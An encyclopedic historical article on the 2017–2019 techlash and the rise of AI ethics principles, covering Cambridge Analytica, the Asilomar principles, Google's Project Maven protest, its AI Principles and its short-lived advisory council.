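# The techlash and the turn to AI ethics principles, 2017 to 2019

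## The backlash against technology companies and the state of AI ethics before March 2018

The techlash was a broad negative reaction to the power of large technology companies, especially those in Silicon Valley, and was most visible from 2017 to 2019. In the same years, companies, governments and research institutes published AI ethics principles, which are lists of values or commitments, usually without legal force, that an organisation says will guide its work on artificial intelligence. Many of the lists published after March 2018 were a response to the backlash, but the earliest were not, and researchers and companies had begun writing them at least a year and a half before that date.

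### The word and its causes

"Techlash" joins "technology" and "backlash". Oxford Languages' *Word of the Year 2018* (2018) traces it to the title of a November 2013 article in The Economist, where it was hyphenated. O'Toole (2019), in *techlash*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reported an isolated use in the magazine Advertising Age in 2000, but there it meant distrust of everything digital. The sense that caught on is narrower and refers to a backlash against companies. In 2018 Oxford shortlisted it for word of the year ("toxic" won), and the Financial Times also made it one of its words of the year, as Green (2021) notes in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*.

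The term "techlash" covered several grievances. During the 2016 US presidential election, fraudulent stories spread widely on social media, and many commentators, including Hillary Clinton, blamed Facebook for Donald Trump's victory. Another grievance was monopoly. In January 2018 the financier George Soros attacked Facebook and Google as a monopolistic "menace" in a speech at the World Economic Forum, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, compared technology to tobacco. Oxford Languages also lists privacy and the effect of social media on mental health among the grievances.

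The grievance closest to AI was about biased algorithms, while most of the others were about how companies behaved. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on software that criminal courts used to score defendants' likelihood of reoffending. According to Green's summary, the software mislabelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants.

Public opinion of technology companies also worsened, though less than talk of a backlash might suggest. Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact* (2019) found that the share of US adults who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019. The share who saw a negative effect rose from 17% to 33%, so positive views were still more common. Support fell by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, perhaps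 for different reasons. In 2018, 55% of Americans told Pew that the companies had too much power and influence, and 72% thought it likely that social media sites censored political views that the companies disliked. These figures don't show which events caused the decline.

The Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* argues that politicians and the press were more hostile to technology companies than the public was. Its best evidence is a Pew poll from late 2017 in which 42% of respondents named technology as the biggest improvement to American life in 50 years, three times as many as named medicine. But the question was about technology rather than the companies, and people can be glad to have their phones while distrusting the companies behind them.

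### Cambridge Analytica

The central case in the backlash came in March 2018, when The New York Times and The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge to target political advertising for Trump's 2016 campaign. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later described how the scheme worked in its complaint against the firm, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019).

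Psychologists at the University of Cambridge had found that they could predict a person's personality from the public Facebook pages the person had "liked". They used a standard scale with five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For example, liking the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*, George W. Bush and hip-hop could suggest a conservative and conventional personality. Cambridge Analytica and its British affiliate, SCL Elections, wanted such scores for American voters.

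Facebook's rules made data collection on this scale possible. When a user logged into an app, it could collect data about that user and their friends, even if the friends had never seen the app. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this, but it gave existing apps another year. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge, already had an app on the platform, which made him an attractive partner. He set up a company, Global Science Research, and converted the app for the purpose.

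Over the summer of 2014, a survey firm recruited Americans in four waves and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions and give the app access to their Facebook accounts. At first, half of them refused to give access. The app then included a statement that it would not download names "or any other identifiable information", but it still collected their Facebook user IDs, which link directly to their profiles.

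Kogan now had both answers and likes for the people who took the survey. He used them to train an algorithm to estimate the traits from likes alone, then ran it on the friends, for whom he had only likes. He generally wanted at least ten likes before trusting a score. The partners then matched the scored profiles to voter records by name, date of birth and location. This produced a file of named voters with predicted personalities and political leanings, which a campaign could use to group similar people and show each group different advertisements.

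The FTC estimated that the app collected data from 250,000 to 270,000 users in the United States and 50 to 65 million of their friends, or roughly 200 friends for each person who took its survey. Facebook estimated that the app had about 300,000 users worldwide and affected up to 87 million people.

The punishment fell mainly on Facebook. On 24 July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty, the largest ever imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy and about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Facebook had been under an FTC order since 2012 not to mislead users about their privacy. The FTC's allegations went beyond Cambridge Analytica. It alleged that Facebook broke the order by sharing data about users' friends with outside developers, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings, and that it continued to share such data until at least June 2018, four years after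 promising to stop. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint against it. In a later opinion, the FTC found that the company had deceived users.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), seized Cambridge Analytica's computers and tried to reconstruct the firm's work from 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. The firm had marketed its methods as secret and powerful, but the ICO's closing letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020) described them as, in the main, "well recognised processes using commonly available technology". Staff had downloaded free data-science libraries, tried the models in them and kept whichever predicted best, which is ordinary practice. The models had some success on the people whose data had trained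 them and were probably much less accurate on anyone else. Internal messages showed that employees doubted the results and worried about what their bosses were telling the public. The firm's marketing claim that it had 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans appeared to be exaggerated.

The ICO also found that the firm was not involved in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries involving the UK Independence Party's data. Kogan's data covered American voters, so it could not have been used in that campaign. The belief that it was has persisted, and Oxford Languages repeats it in its entry for "techlash", which describes campaigns using the Facebook data "on both sides of the Atlantic".

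It is harder to settle whether any of this changed votes in the United States, because the ICO could not establish from the digital evidence which of Kogan's data, if any, went into which part of a campaign. The political scientist Eitan Hersh told a Senate committee in May 2018 that no public evidence showed the firm's targeting to be effective, and that the idea seemed implausible to him, Tufts Now reported. Persuading voters in a presidential race is difficult, and the effect wears off fast. But Hersh said nobody knew the effect of efforts to discourage people from voting. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's review of 49 field experiments, cited in The Nation's *What Netflix’s ‘Great Hack’ Gets Wrong About Cambridge Analytica*, supports his scepticism about persuasion. It found that most paid persuasion in general elections had no discernible effect on people's choice of candidate.

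Even accurate personality scores might have added little to a campaign's targeting. *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses* (2018) showed that militarism was easier to predict from a person's posts than four of the five standard personality traits. The two features with the most weight in that prediction were the words "xbox" and "man", and a campaign could find men who play video games without a psychological model.

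Later experiments have not settled whether tailoring political messages to individuals makes them more persuasive. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had British participants rate political advertisements and found that people gave slightly higher ratings to those that suited their own level of openness. They calculated that a typical improvement in the match would lead about 2,500 more of every 100,000 readers to find a message persuasive. That could matter in a close election, but the participants were rating advertisements on a five-point scale, not voting. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured people's positions on four issues after they read a message written by the AI model GPT-4. Messages tailored to the reader moved opinion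 by 4.8 percentage points on average and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica swung an election, and a large effect looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

Only one step in this process involved AI. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a person wrote, turned likes into scores. This use of machine learning was fairly routine, and the scandal was about personal data. The wrongdoing was in the permissions that released friends' data and the false assurance that won consent. The FTC charged the firm with deception, not with anything the algorithm did. The scandal still mattered a great deal to AI ethics because the public story was about software that could infer a stranger's character and exploit it. Green places it among the shocks that drove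 the growth of "tech ethics", along with biased algorithms and Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to find objects in drone footage.

### AI ethics at the start of 2018

Before these shocks, most people who worked on the ethics of AI belonged to one of two research communities. Fairness and accountability researchers studied the harm that automated systems were already doing to people, such as discrimination, surveillance and unexplained decisions. AI safety researchers worked on keeping AI systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing serious unintended harm.

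Fairness researchers had been meeting for over four years in workshops attached to larger conferences. On 23 and 24 February 2018, about three weeks before the Cambridge Analytica story, they held their first separate conference, FAT* (fairness, accountability and transparency), at New York University. The organisers, now ACM FAccT, expected more than 450 people for 17 papers and six tutorials. Of the two prize-winning papers, one worked out mathematically how much accuracy a classifier must give up to become fairer, and the other examined a risk model that helped child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to a maltreatment hotline to look into. Google and Facebook's research arm were among the funders, so two of the companies that the public was turning against were already helping to pay for research into the harms of algorithms. Green also counts three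 new university institutes or programmes in 2017 alone, including the AI Now Institute at New York University.

AI safety researchers had produced something closer to a charter. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered academics and company researchers at Asilomar in California, following a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. All three founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge attended the Asilomar meeting (CSER, 2017). According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers condensed existing reports into a draft list of principles, revised it after surveying attendees, had small groups rewrite it at the meeting and then polled everyone on each version. They kept only the principles that at least 90% supported.

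The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains the 23 principles that met a 90% threshold for agreement, sorted into research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Some would have suited the fairness researchers. Under one, any autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit, which applies directly to the courtroom scores that ProPublica had investigated. Two others concern control over personal data. But no principle mentions discrimination, and the last group covers AI systems that improve themselves and superintelligence, which people should develop only "for the benefit of all humanity". The 90% threshold also favours wording that few can object to. For example, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" does not specify who should refrain from building which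 weapons.

Despite agreement on the text, there was a dispute about priorities. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and accepted the one that warns against assuming upper limits on future AI. But he complained that it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was imminent, and called this a distraction from likelier problems such as job loss. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville answered such doubts by comparing AI to cryptography, where researchers plan for the worst case by default. He argued that preparing for a maximally capable AI does no harm if the assumption turns out to be wrong. The analogy does not address Weld's concern that such preparation takes attention away from other problems.

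On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that was to "formulate best practices" and provide a forum for discussion (Suleyman, *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, 2016). It opened with eight tenets of responsible development on its website (McGill University, *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines*, 2016). Civil society groups joined later but had limited influence. One of them, the human rights organisation Access Now, resigned in 2020 and said it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitude of its member companies.

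DeepMind set up an ethics unit in October 2017. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that "technology is not value neutral". TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) lists the unit's five principles: research should serve the social and environmental good, rest on rigorous evidence, be open about its funding and methods, include diverse voices and take account of public opinion. The unit brought AI ethics and AI safety together in one company. DeepMind already had a technical safety team (DeepMind, 2017), and the ethics unit's fellows included Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for work on superintelligence.

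Microsoft published *The Future Computed* on 17 January 2018, with six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. The vocabulary is largely that of the fairness researchers, and "safety" shares a heading with reliability. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* dates the first version of the principles to 2016. By January 2018, Google owned DeepMind, had co-founded the Partnership on AI and had helped to fund FAT*, but it had not yet published AI principles in its own name.

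## Project Maven and Google's AI Principles, 2017 to 2018

Google published its AI principles on 7 June 2018, after thousands of its employees objected to its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

### What Maven did and what Google supplied

Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven on 26 April 2017. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he told the team to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS). The drones recorded far more video than people could watch. According to Allen (2017), a defence analyst, a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's footage. Most of the work consisted of tedious tasks, such as counting cars and people on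 a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

To build the software, people first labelled more than 150,000 images by hand. Developers trained neural networks on them, gave early versions to the analysts and revised the software when the analysts found problems. The finished software picked out objects in up to 38 categories, including vehicles and people, and flagged them for a person to review. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the team, hoped it would let one analyst do the work of two or three. He also said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

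Accounts of how well Maven worked differ. Allen wrote in December 2017, the month the first algorithms reached analysts, that users praised it strongly. The journalist Katrina Manson, who conducted hundreds of interviews for her history of Maven, gives a less flattering account, according to Kraus's review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026). Special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Later it spotted someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

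Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia. A spokesperson told the news site Gizmodo that Google was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data, and that the technology was "for non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, gave spotting landmines as an example, Data Center Knowledge reported. According to an internal timeline leaked to The Intercept, Google's involvement went beyond supplying free software. Its team visited an air force base to meet the analysts who would use the product, kept improving it with the military, including its user interface, and considered taking on "more challenging use-cases".

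Google kept quiet about the contract because it feared publicity. In emails from September 2017, published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Aileen Black of the defence sales team explained that the contract barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned that the deal was "red meat to the media" and would endanger the company's image as a maker of "Humanistic AI". Neither objected to the work itself in the published extracts. Black expected the news to get out eventually and asked whether Google should release it on its own terms. But The Intercept (2019) revealed that she also worried about Freedom of Information Act requests and wrote of "the need to keep Google under the radar". The Pentagon later found 5,000 pages about Google's role and withheld all of them.

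### The protest

Google employees learned of the project in late February 2018, when someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list, and they argued about it for a week. Some were outraged, while others thought it raised ethical questions that the company needed to discuss. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* broke the story on Gizmodo on 6 March. The same day, The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) revealed the arrangement with ECS Federal.

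Greene assured employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. They answered in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which became public on 4 April. The letter, reproduced in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, opens with the sentence "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". It ends by demanding that Google cancel the project immediately and "draft, publicize and enforce" a clear policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

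The employees accepted that Greene had excluded a narrow set of direct uses, but replied that Google was building the technology for the military, which could easily use it for those tasks once it had it. They also rejected the excuse that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too, arguing that Google's motto ("don't be evil") and direct reach into billions of lives set it apart. They made a commercial argument as well as a moral one, saying the contract would damage the company's brand and "its ability to compete for talent".

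The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it, and over 4,000 by early June. About a dozen employees resigned. In May the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who oppose autonomous weapons, published an open letter in support of the employees. Casilli was among the first signatories (*An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*, 2018), and more than 700 academics had signed by the end of the month. The academics wanted Google to end the contract. They also wanted Google and its parent, Alphabet, to promise not to use the personal data the companies collected for military purposes, which the employees had not demanded.

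On 1 June Greene told cloud staff at a meeting that Google would not renew the contract. Work would continue until the contract expired in March 2019. The Intercept noted that the company had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

Greene's announcement came a day after The Intercept published the leaked emails. They had embarrassed her because she had told staff that the contract was for "only" $9 million. Black had put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million in an email, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Google's share works out to $10 million a year, so Greene may have meant a yearly figure, though The Intercept mentions no period in its account of her remark.

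In the same email, Black told colleagues that Maven would expand and that spending was "budgeted at 250 M" a year. This much larger figure was probably the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme, of which Google would have received only part, though The Intercept took it as Google's expected revenue and repeated that in later articles. The wording suggests Pentagon spending, and other figures are consistent with that. Allen put Maven's price at about $70 million in 2017, and the Pentagon added $100 million the following spring. Wikipedia's article *Project Maven* gives funding of $221 million for fiscal 2020 and a request of $250 million for the year after. Greene still seems to have understated the contract.

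The emails help explain why Google wanted a small contract. In them, Black tied Maven directly to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud. The Intercept identified that plan as the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also "fast tracking" the security certification that Google's cloud needed for government work, which Black called "priceless".

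### The text of the principles

Google set out seven objectives in Pichai's post of 7 June. AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be available only for uses that fit the other principles. Some of this, such as the promise of explanations and appeals, came from fairness and accountability research. The safety objective refers to "best practices in AI safety research". Pichai described the objectives as "concrete standards" that would govern research, products and business decisions.

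Google also listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technology that causes or is likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" (the weapons pledge)
- technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technology whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

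Pichai added that Google would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Each exclusion has an important qualifier. Under the clause on overall harm, Google may proceed despite a material risk if it believes that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risk. The people at risk have no part in that judgment.

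The words "principal" and "directly" in the weapons pledge leave room for technology that contributes to injury indirectly or as a secondary use. Miles Brundage, then an AI policy researcher at Oxford, noticed that a ban on "injury to people" might also allow cyberattacks and autonomous weapons aimed at buildings, as Bloomberg's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* reported. But if the words about injury qualify only "other technologies", the pledge covers every weapon, whatever its target. Pichai's plainer statement that Google was not developing AI "for use in weapons" favours this stricter reading.

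The surveillance clause relies on norms that hardly exist, so a company can't easily violate it. Peter Asaro of The New School, who had organised the academics' letter, pointed out that governments still dispute the rules on espionage, mass surveillance and drone surveillance.

No one outside Google could enforce the principles. A person familiar with Google's plans told Bloomberg that the company would build them into its existing product reviews and set up an internal review board. The principles do not provide for an external auditor, publication of decisions or a penalty for a breach. Google could also rewrite them. A later version, Google's *AI Principles*, says that the list of exclusions "may evolve", and in February 2025 the company removed the weapons pledge.

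### Would the principles have stopped Maven?

Maven is a good test of the wording because Google wrote it in response to Maven. Under the clause on overall harm, Google could have conceded a risk to people on the ground and weighed it against the lives that better intelligence might save. Greene made roughly this case in a separate post for Google's cloud customers on the day Google published the principles. She described Maven as "low-res object identification" and wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent".

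The weapons pledge is harder to apply. An object detector is not a weapon, and Work wrote in his memo that its purpose was to relieve analysts and produce more intelligence. But analysts used that intelligence for drone strikes on ISIS, so the software did help to injure people. Whether it did so "directly" depends on how much weight one gives to the people who reviewed its output and decided whether to strike. Drone video is plainly surveillance, and Conger and Cameron reported that Maven could help to track individuals between locations. But Asaro's objection applies here too, because there was no settled norm for this surveillance to violate. A reviewer who wanted to approve Maven could have done so under a reasonable reading of the text.

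The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons* reported that the guidelines hypothetically permitted work like Maven because it was non-offensive. A company representative thought the project was still too close for comfort, and said Google would probably not have taken part had the principles existed earlier. Bloomberg reported the same answer more firmly, saying that Google would not have bid. In both accounts, the refusal came more from managers' caution than from the rule, so less cautious managers could later accept similar work under the same principles.

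This was much less than the employees had asked for. They wanted a permanent ban on all "warfare technology", a term that would cover surveillance and targeting aids as well as weapons, and they wanted it to bind Google's contractors. Google's text is narrower, does not mention contractors and does not guarantee that the limits will last. Google also did not cancel Maven immediately. Greene replied that "Google Cloud honors its contracts" and promised only not to seek follow-on work. The employees did get a public policy, which Google had not had before. Staff described its reception inside the company as lukewarm. One signatory of the letter told Bloomberg that the surveillance limit was welcome but its language was too cautious.

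### The case for doing the work

Work, who had left the Pentagon by then, thought that Google's employees had made a moral mistake. In Bloomberg's *Ex-Defense Official ‘Alarmed’ About Google Retreat From AI Plan*, he conceded that Maven "might wind up with us taking a shot" but said that it "could easily save lives" and that the employees had therefore created "an enormous moral hazard for themselves". He seems to have meant that people who withhold a protective technology share the blame for deaths it would have prevented. In remarks reported by C4ISRNET (2018), he argued that Maven's output might save 500 Americans, allies or innocent civilians from an attack, and that people would review it before any strike. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*, he also said that the Pentagon had deliberately started with the "absolute least objectionable thing" it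 could find.

He also accused Google of a double standard because it was planning an AI centre in China, and Work believed that the Chinese government would get whatever the centre produced. Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018) took its headline from this complaint. He was right to question Google's consistency, but that doesn't show that Maven was right, since an employee could object to both Maven and work for China. Many employees did object to work for China later that year, when they learned that Google was developing a censored search engine for use there.

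The employees had already answered the point about human review in their letter. They wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology to third parties, so having a human analyst further down the line did not settle the matter for them. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson that people always make the claim about saving lives and "don't really specify how".

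Kraus thinks her complaint is easy to dispute if taken literally, because software can spot civilians whom a tired analyst misses. He considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear, since faster targeting may also lead commanders to order more strikes. One member of the Maven team went further than Work and blamed Google's resistance for a US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Nobody had used Maven in that strike, and he argued that its algorithms would have prevented the mistake. This claim has little support, since the early detector was often wrong and Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended. It would hold only if two more years of Google's help had made the software reliable enough to change that decision.

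### Why the protest worked

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributes the employees' success to their bargaining power, their ability to harm the other side if it refuses to agree while avoiding harm themselves. He takes five factors from labour economics and finds that four favoured AI workers.

Google's services need constant maintenance, so management can't easily wait out a dispute, and the company depends on the goodwill of ordinary consumers. Its AI specialists were also scarce and hard to replace. Estimates of the worldwide supply of AI talent ran from about 22,000 people to 300,000, and newcomers with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. These workers were willing to act together and to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared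 with 5% of technology workers generally. However, few belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements, which weakened their bargaining position.

The employees warned that Project Maven would hurt Google's ability to compete for talent. Only about a dozen resigned, but Google recruited from a small, close-knit field and had reason to worry that other people would not apply.

Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, though. Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce also employed specialists who were hard to replace, and Belfield himself lists their employees' letters in 2018, including protests against work for US immigration agencies, as less clearly successful. Maven was easier to give up because Google's share was worth perhaps $15 million, a trivial sum for the company, and Google had already received the bad publicity. Withdrawing risked the larger contracts that Maven was supposed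 to lead to, but Google could still hope to win some of those.

Belfield expected the supply of specialists to grow and thought this might weaken them if demand did not keep up. The employees' influence has declined since. Fortune (2026) reported that close to 600 Google employees signed a letter that year against letting the military use the company's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and that management went ahead anyway.

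### JEDI and the handover

In June 2018 a Google representative told The Verge that the company would pursue the parts of JEDI, another large contract, that fitted its AI principles. In October it dropped out of the bidding. If Google had a good chance of winning, this meant giving up far more than it had with Maven, but its chances were doubtful. Conger and Cameron had noted in March that Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services for secret government data and that Google had nothing similar. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that Google lost business because of the principles.

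Google's part in Maven ended in March 2019. Kent Walker, the company's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email that another technology company would take over but would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. In the email, which The Intercept obtained, Walker stressed that this was basic computing and did not include Google's AI products. He did not name the new contractor, but he wrote that Google's internal ethics review had approved it.

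The arrangement fits the principles as Google wrote them. Under the seventh objective, reviewers consider whether Google is providing a general-purpose tool or a custom solution, and rented computing power is a very general tool. The arrangement is harder to reconcile with the view that Google should not be in the business of war. The Maven team also kept using the algorithms Google had supplied. Another company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work.

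## Google after the principles: the walkout, the failed advisory council and the end of the weapons pledge

Google's AI Principles were a public policy, but employees had no part in applying them. Over the following year, employees demanded a say in more of the company's decisions, and Google tried to get outside advice on AI.

### The walkout and Dragonfly

About 20,000 Google employees walked out on 1 November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual misconduct. A week earlier, The New York Times had reported that Google paid Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android software, $90 million when he left in 2014, even though the company had concluded that an accusation of sexual misconduct against him was credible. Rubin denied the accusation.

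The organisers wanted Google to end forced arbitration, which kept harassment and discrimination claims out of court. They also demanded equal pay and opportunity, a public report on harassment, a safe and anonymous way to report misconduct, a chief diversity officer who answered directly to the chief executive, and an employee representative on the board. A week later Google made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, and in early 2019 it extended this to all disputes with its employees. It also promised more detail about its investigations, but did not give employees a seat on the board.

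Some organisers of the walkout, which was not about AI, had also organised the AI protests. One was Meredith Whittaker, a Google employee and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, who had helped to lead the protest against Project Maven. The protesters also all wanted a say in what the company did. Employees had asked for this in August 2018, after The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a project to build a censored search engine for China. About 1,400 of them signed a letter asking to know what they were building and to have ordinary staff represented in ethics reviews. Google told a Senate committee in July 2019 that it had ended the project.

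### The advisory council

Google looked outside the company for advice instead. On 26 March 2019 Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). It was to consider difficult questions that came up under the AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. It had eight members:

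- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, an applied mathematician in South Africa
- Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Bath
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford
- Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of Trumbull, an automation company with defence work
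- Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- De Kai, a language-processing researcher in Hong Kong

They were to meet four times during 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, writing that he didn't believe the council was "the right forum" for work on fairness, rights and inclusion, and declined to explain further. On 1 April, employees calling themselves Googlers Against Transphobia published a petition to remove James. By that evening 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Common Dreams put the final count at nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders.

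The Heritage Foundation took a hard line on immigration and had argued against legal protection for LGBTQ people. The petitioners also pointed to James's tweets, including one opposing the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination on the basis of sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. Their case also rested on the fact that AI systems make more mistakes about some groups than others, and some have misidentified transgender people. An employee who helped draft the petition told MIT Technology Review that AI fails "for exactly the populations" that Heritage's policies were already aiming to harm. The petitioners concluded that representatives of vulnerable communities should be "at the center of decision-making" about AI. In *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019), Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google employee who signed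 the petition, said that staff had been asking Google to involve marginalised people and it had done the opposite.

This is a good argument for adding people to the council, but it doesn't by itself rule out James, since a council could include both her and the people she disagreed with. To exclude her, the petitioners also had to argue that her views fell outside the range of disagreement a company should accept in its advisers. The employee who helped draft the petition made that argument, saying that James was more than a conservative voice and "denies trans people exist".

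Gibbens drew objections because her company developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and her appointment reopened the argument about Maven. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have chosen her and James to appease its critics on the right. Its evidence was mainly the timing. Pichai met President Trump in the same period, and Trump tweeted afterwards that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. Military".

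Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The company said that ATEAC could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

### What the council could have done

Bryson, who had refused to resign, thought the campaign had done harm. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, she wrote that the council would have spent a whole day of its first meeting testing Google's draft policy on face recognition. She planned to ask whether the policy covered other ways of learning about people, such as their posture, their speech and laughter, or how they use a pen on a tablet. Google had told her it wanted members who knew things its staff didn't and would say exactly what they thought, but would also listen and change their minds. On this view, a divided council was more likely to find the policy's weaknesses.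 Bryson believed that everyone would be less safe without the council, especially the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked it.

Her case depends on Google listening to the council. She had spoken to Google staff who seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what face recognition could do, which is some reason to think they would have listened, but the council never met. Her argument also doesn't address the petitioners' objection to giving James the standing of a Google adviser. In a 2024 postscript, Bryson noted that Trump's allies had later criticised James and that Heritage had replaced her in 2021 with a leader who wanted to institutionalise "Trumpism". James looks moderate compared with her successor, but that doesn't change what James had said about transgender people.

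Most of the dispute was about who should sit on the council, but the council would have had little power whoever its members were. Bryson stressed that Google had never meant to give it executive control and that it was not an ethics board. Walker's announcement did not commit Google to following the council's advice or to explaining why it had rejected any. A transgender activist appointed in James's place would still have had little part in Google's decisions.

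An adviser can be useful without a veto. To find a gap in a draft policy, Bryson needed only to see the draft and have someone at Google take her seriously. But a summary of discussions might not have shown outsiders whether Google had acted on the advice. Google could also close the council at any time, and did so with a note at the top of the blog post that had announced the council's creation.

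### The retaliation claims

On 22 April 2019 Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, a YouTube marketing manager who had also helped to organise the walkout, accused Google of punishing them for their activism. Kowitt (2019) obtained their internal letter, which ten other employees also signed, and reported on it in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*.

Whittaker wrote that after Google dissolved ATEAC, managers told her that her role would change dramatically and that to stay, she would have to give up her work on AI ethics, including at the AI Now Institute. Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout, she learned she would be demoted and lose half the people who reported to her. When she complained, she wrote, her manager began to ignore her and she was told to take medical leave, though she wasn't ill. She said Google investigated and reversed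 the demotion only after she hired a lawyer.

Google replied that "there has been no retaliation here". It said that it prohibited retaliation and investigated all allegations, and that it regularly reassigned and reorganised staff as its business changed. The timing and the reversal of Stapleton's demotion support the two women's account, though a company may also reverse a demotion to avoid a lawsuit. Both women had left Google by the end of July 2019.

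### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its AI Principles with a shorter version that dropped the list of excluded applications, including the weapons pledge and the clause on surveillance. The Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reported that Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

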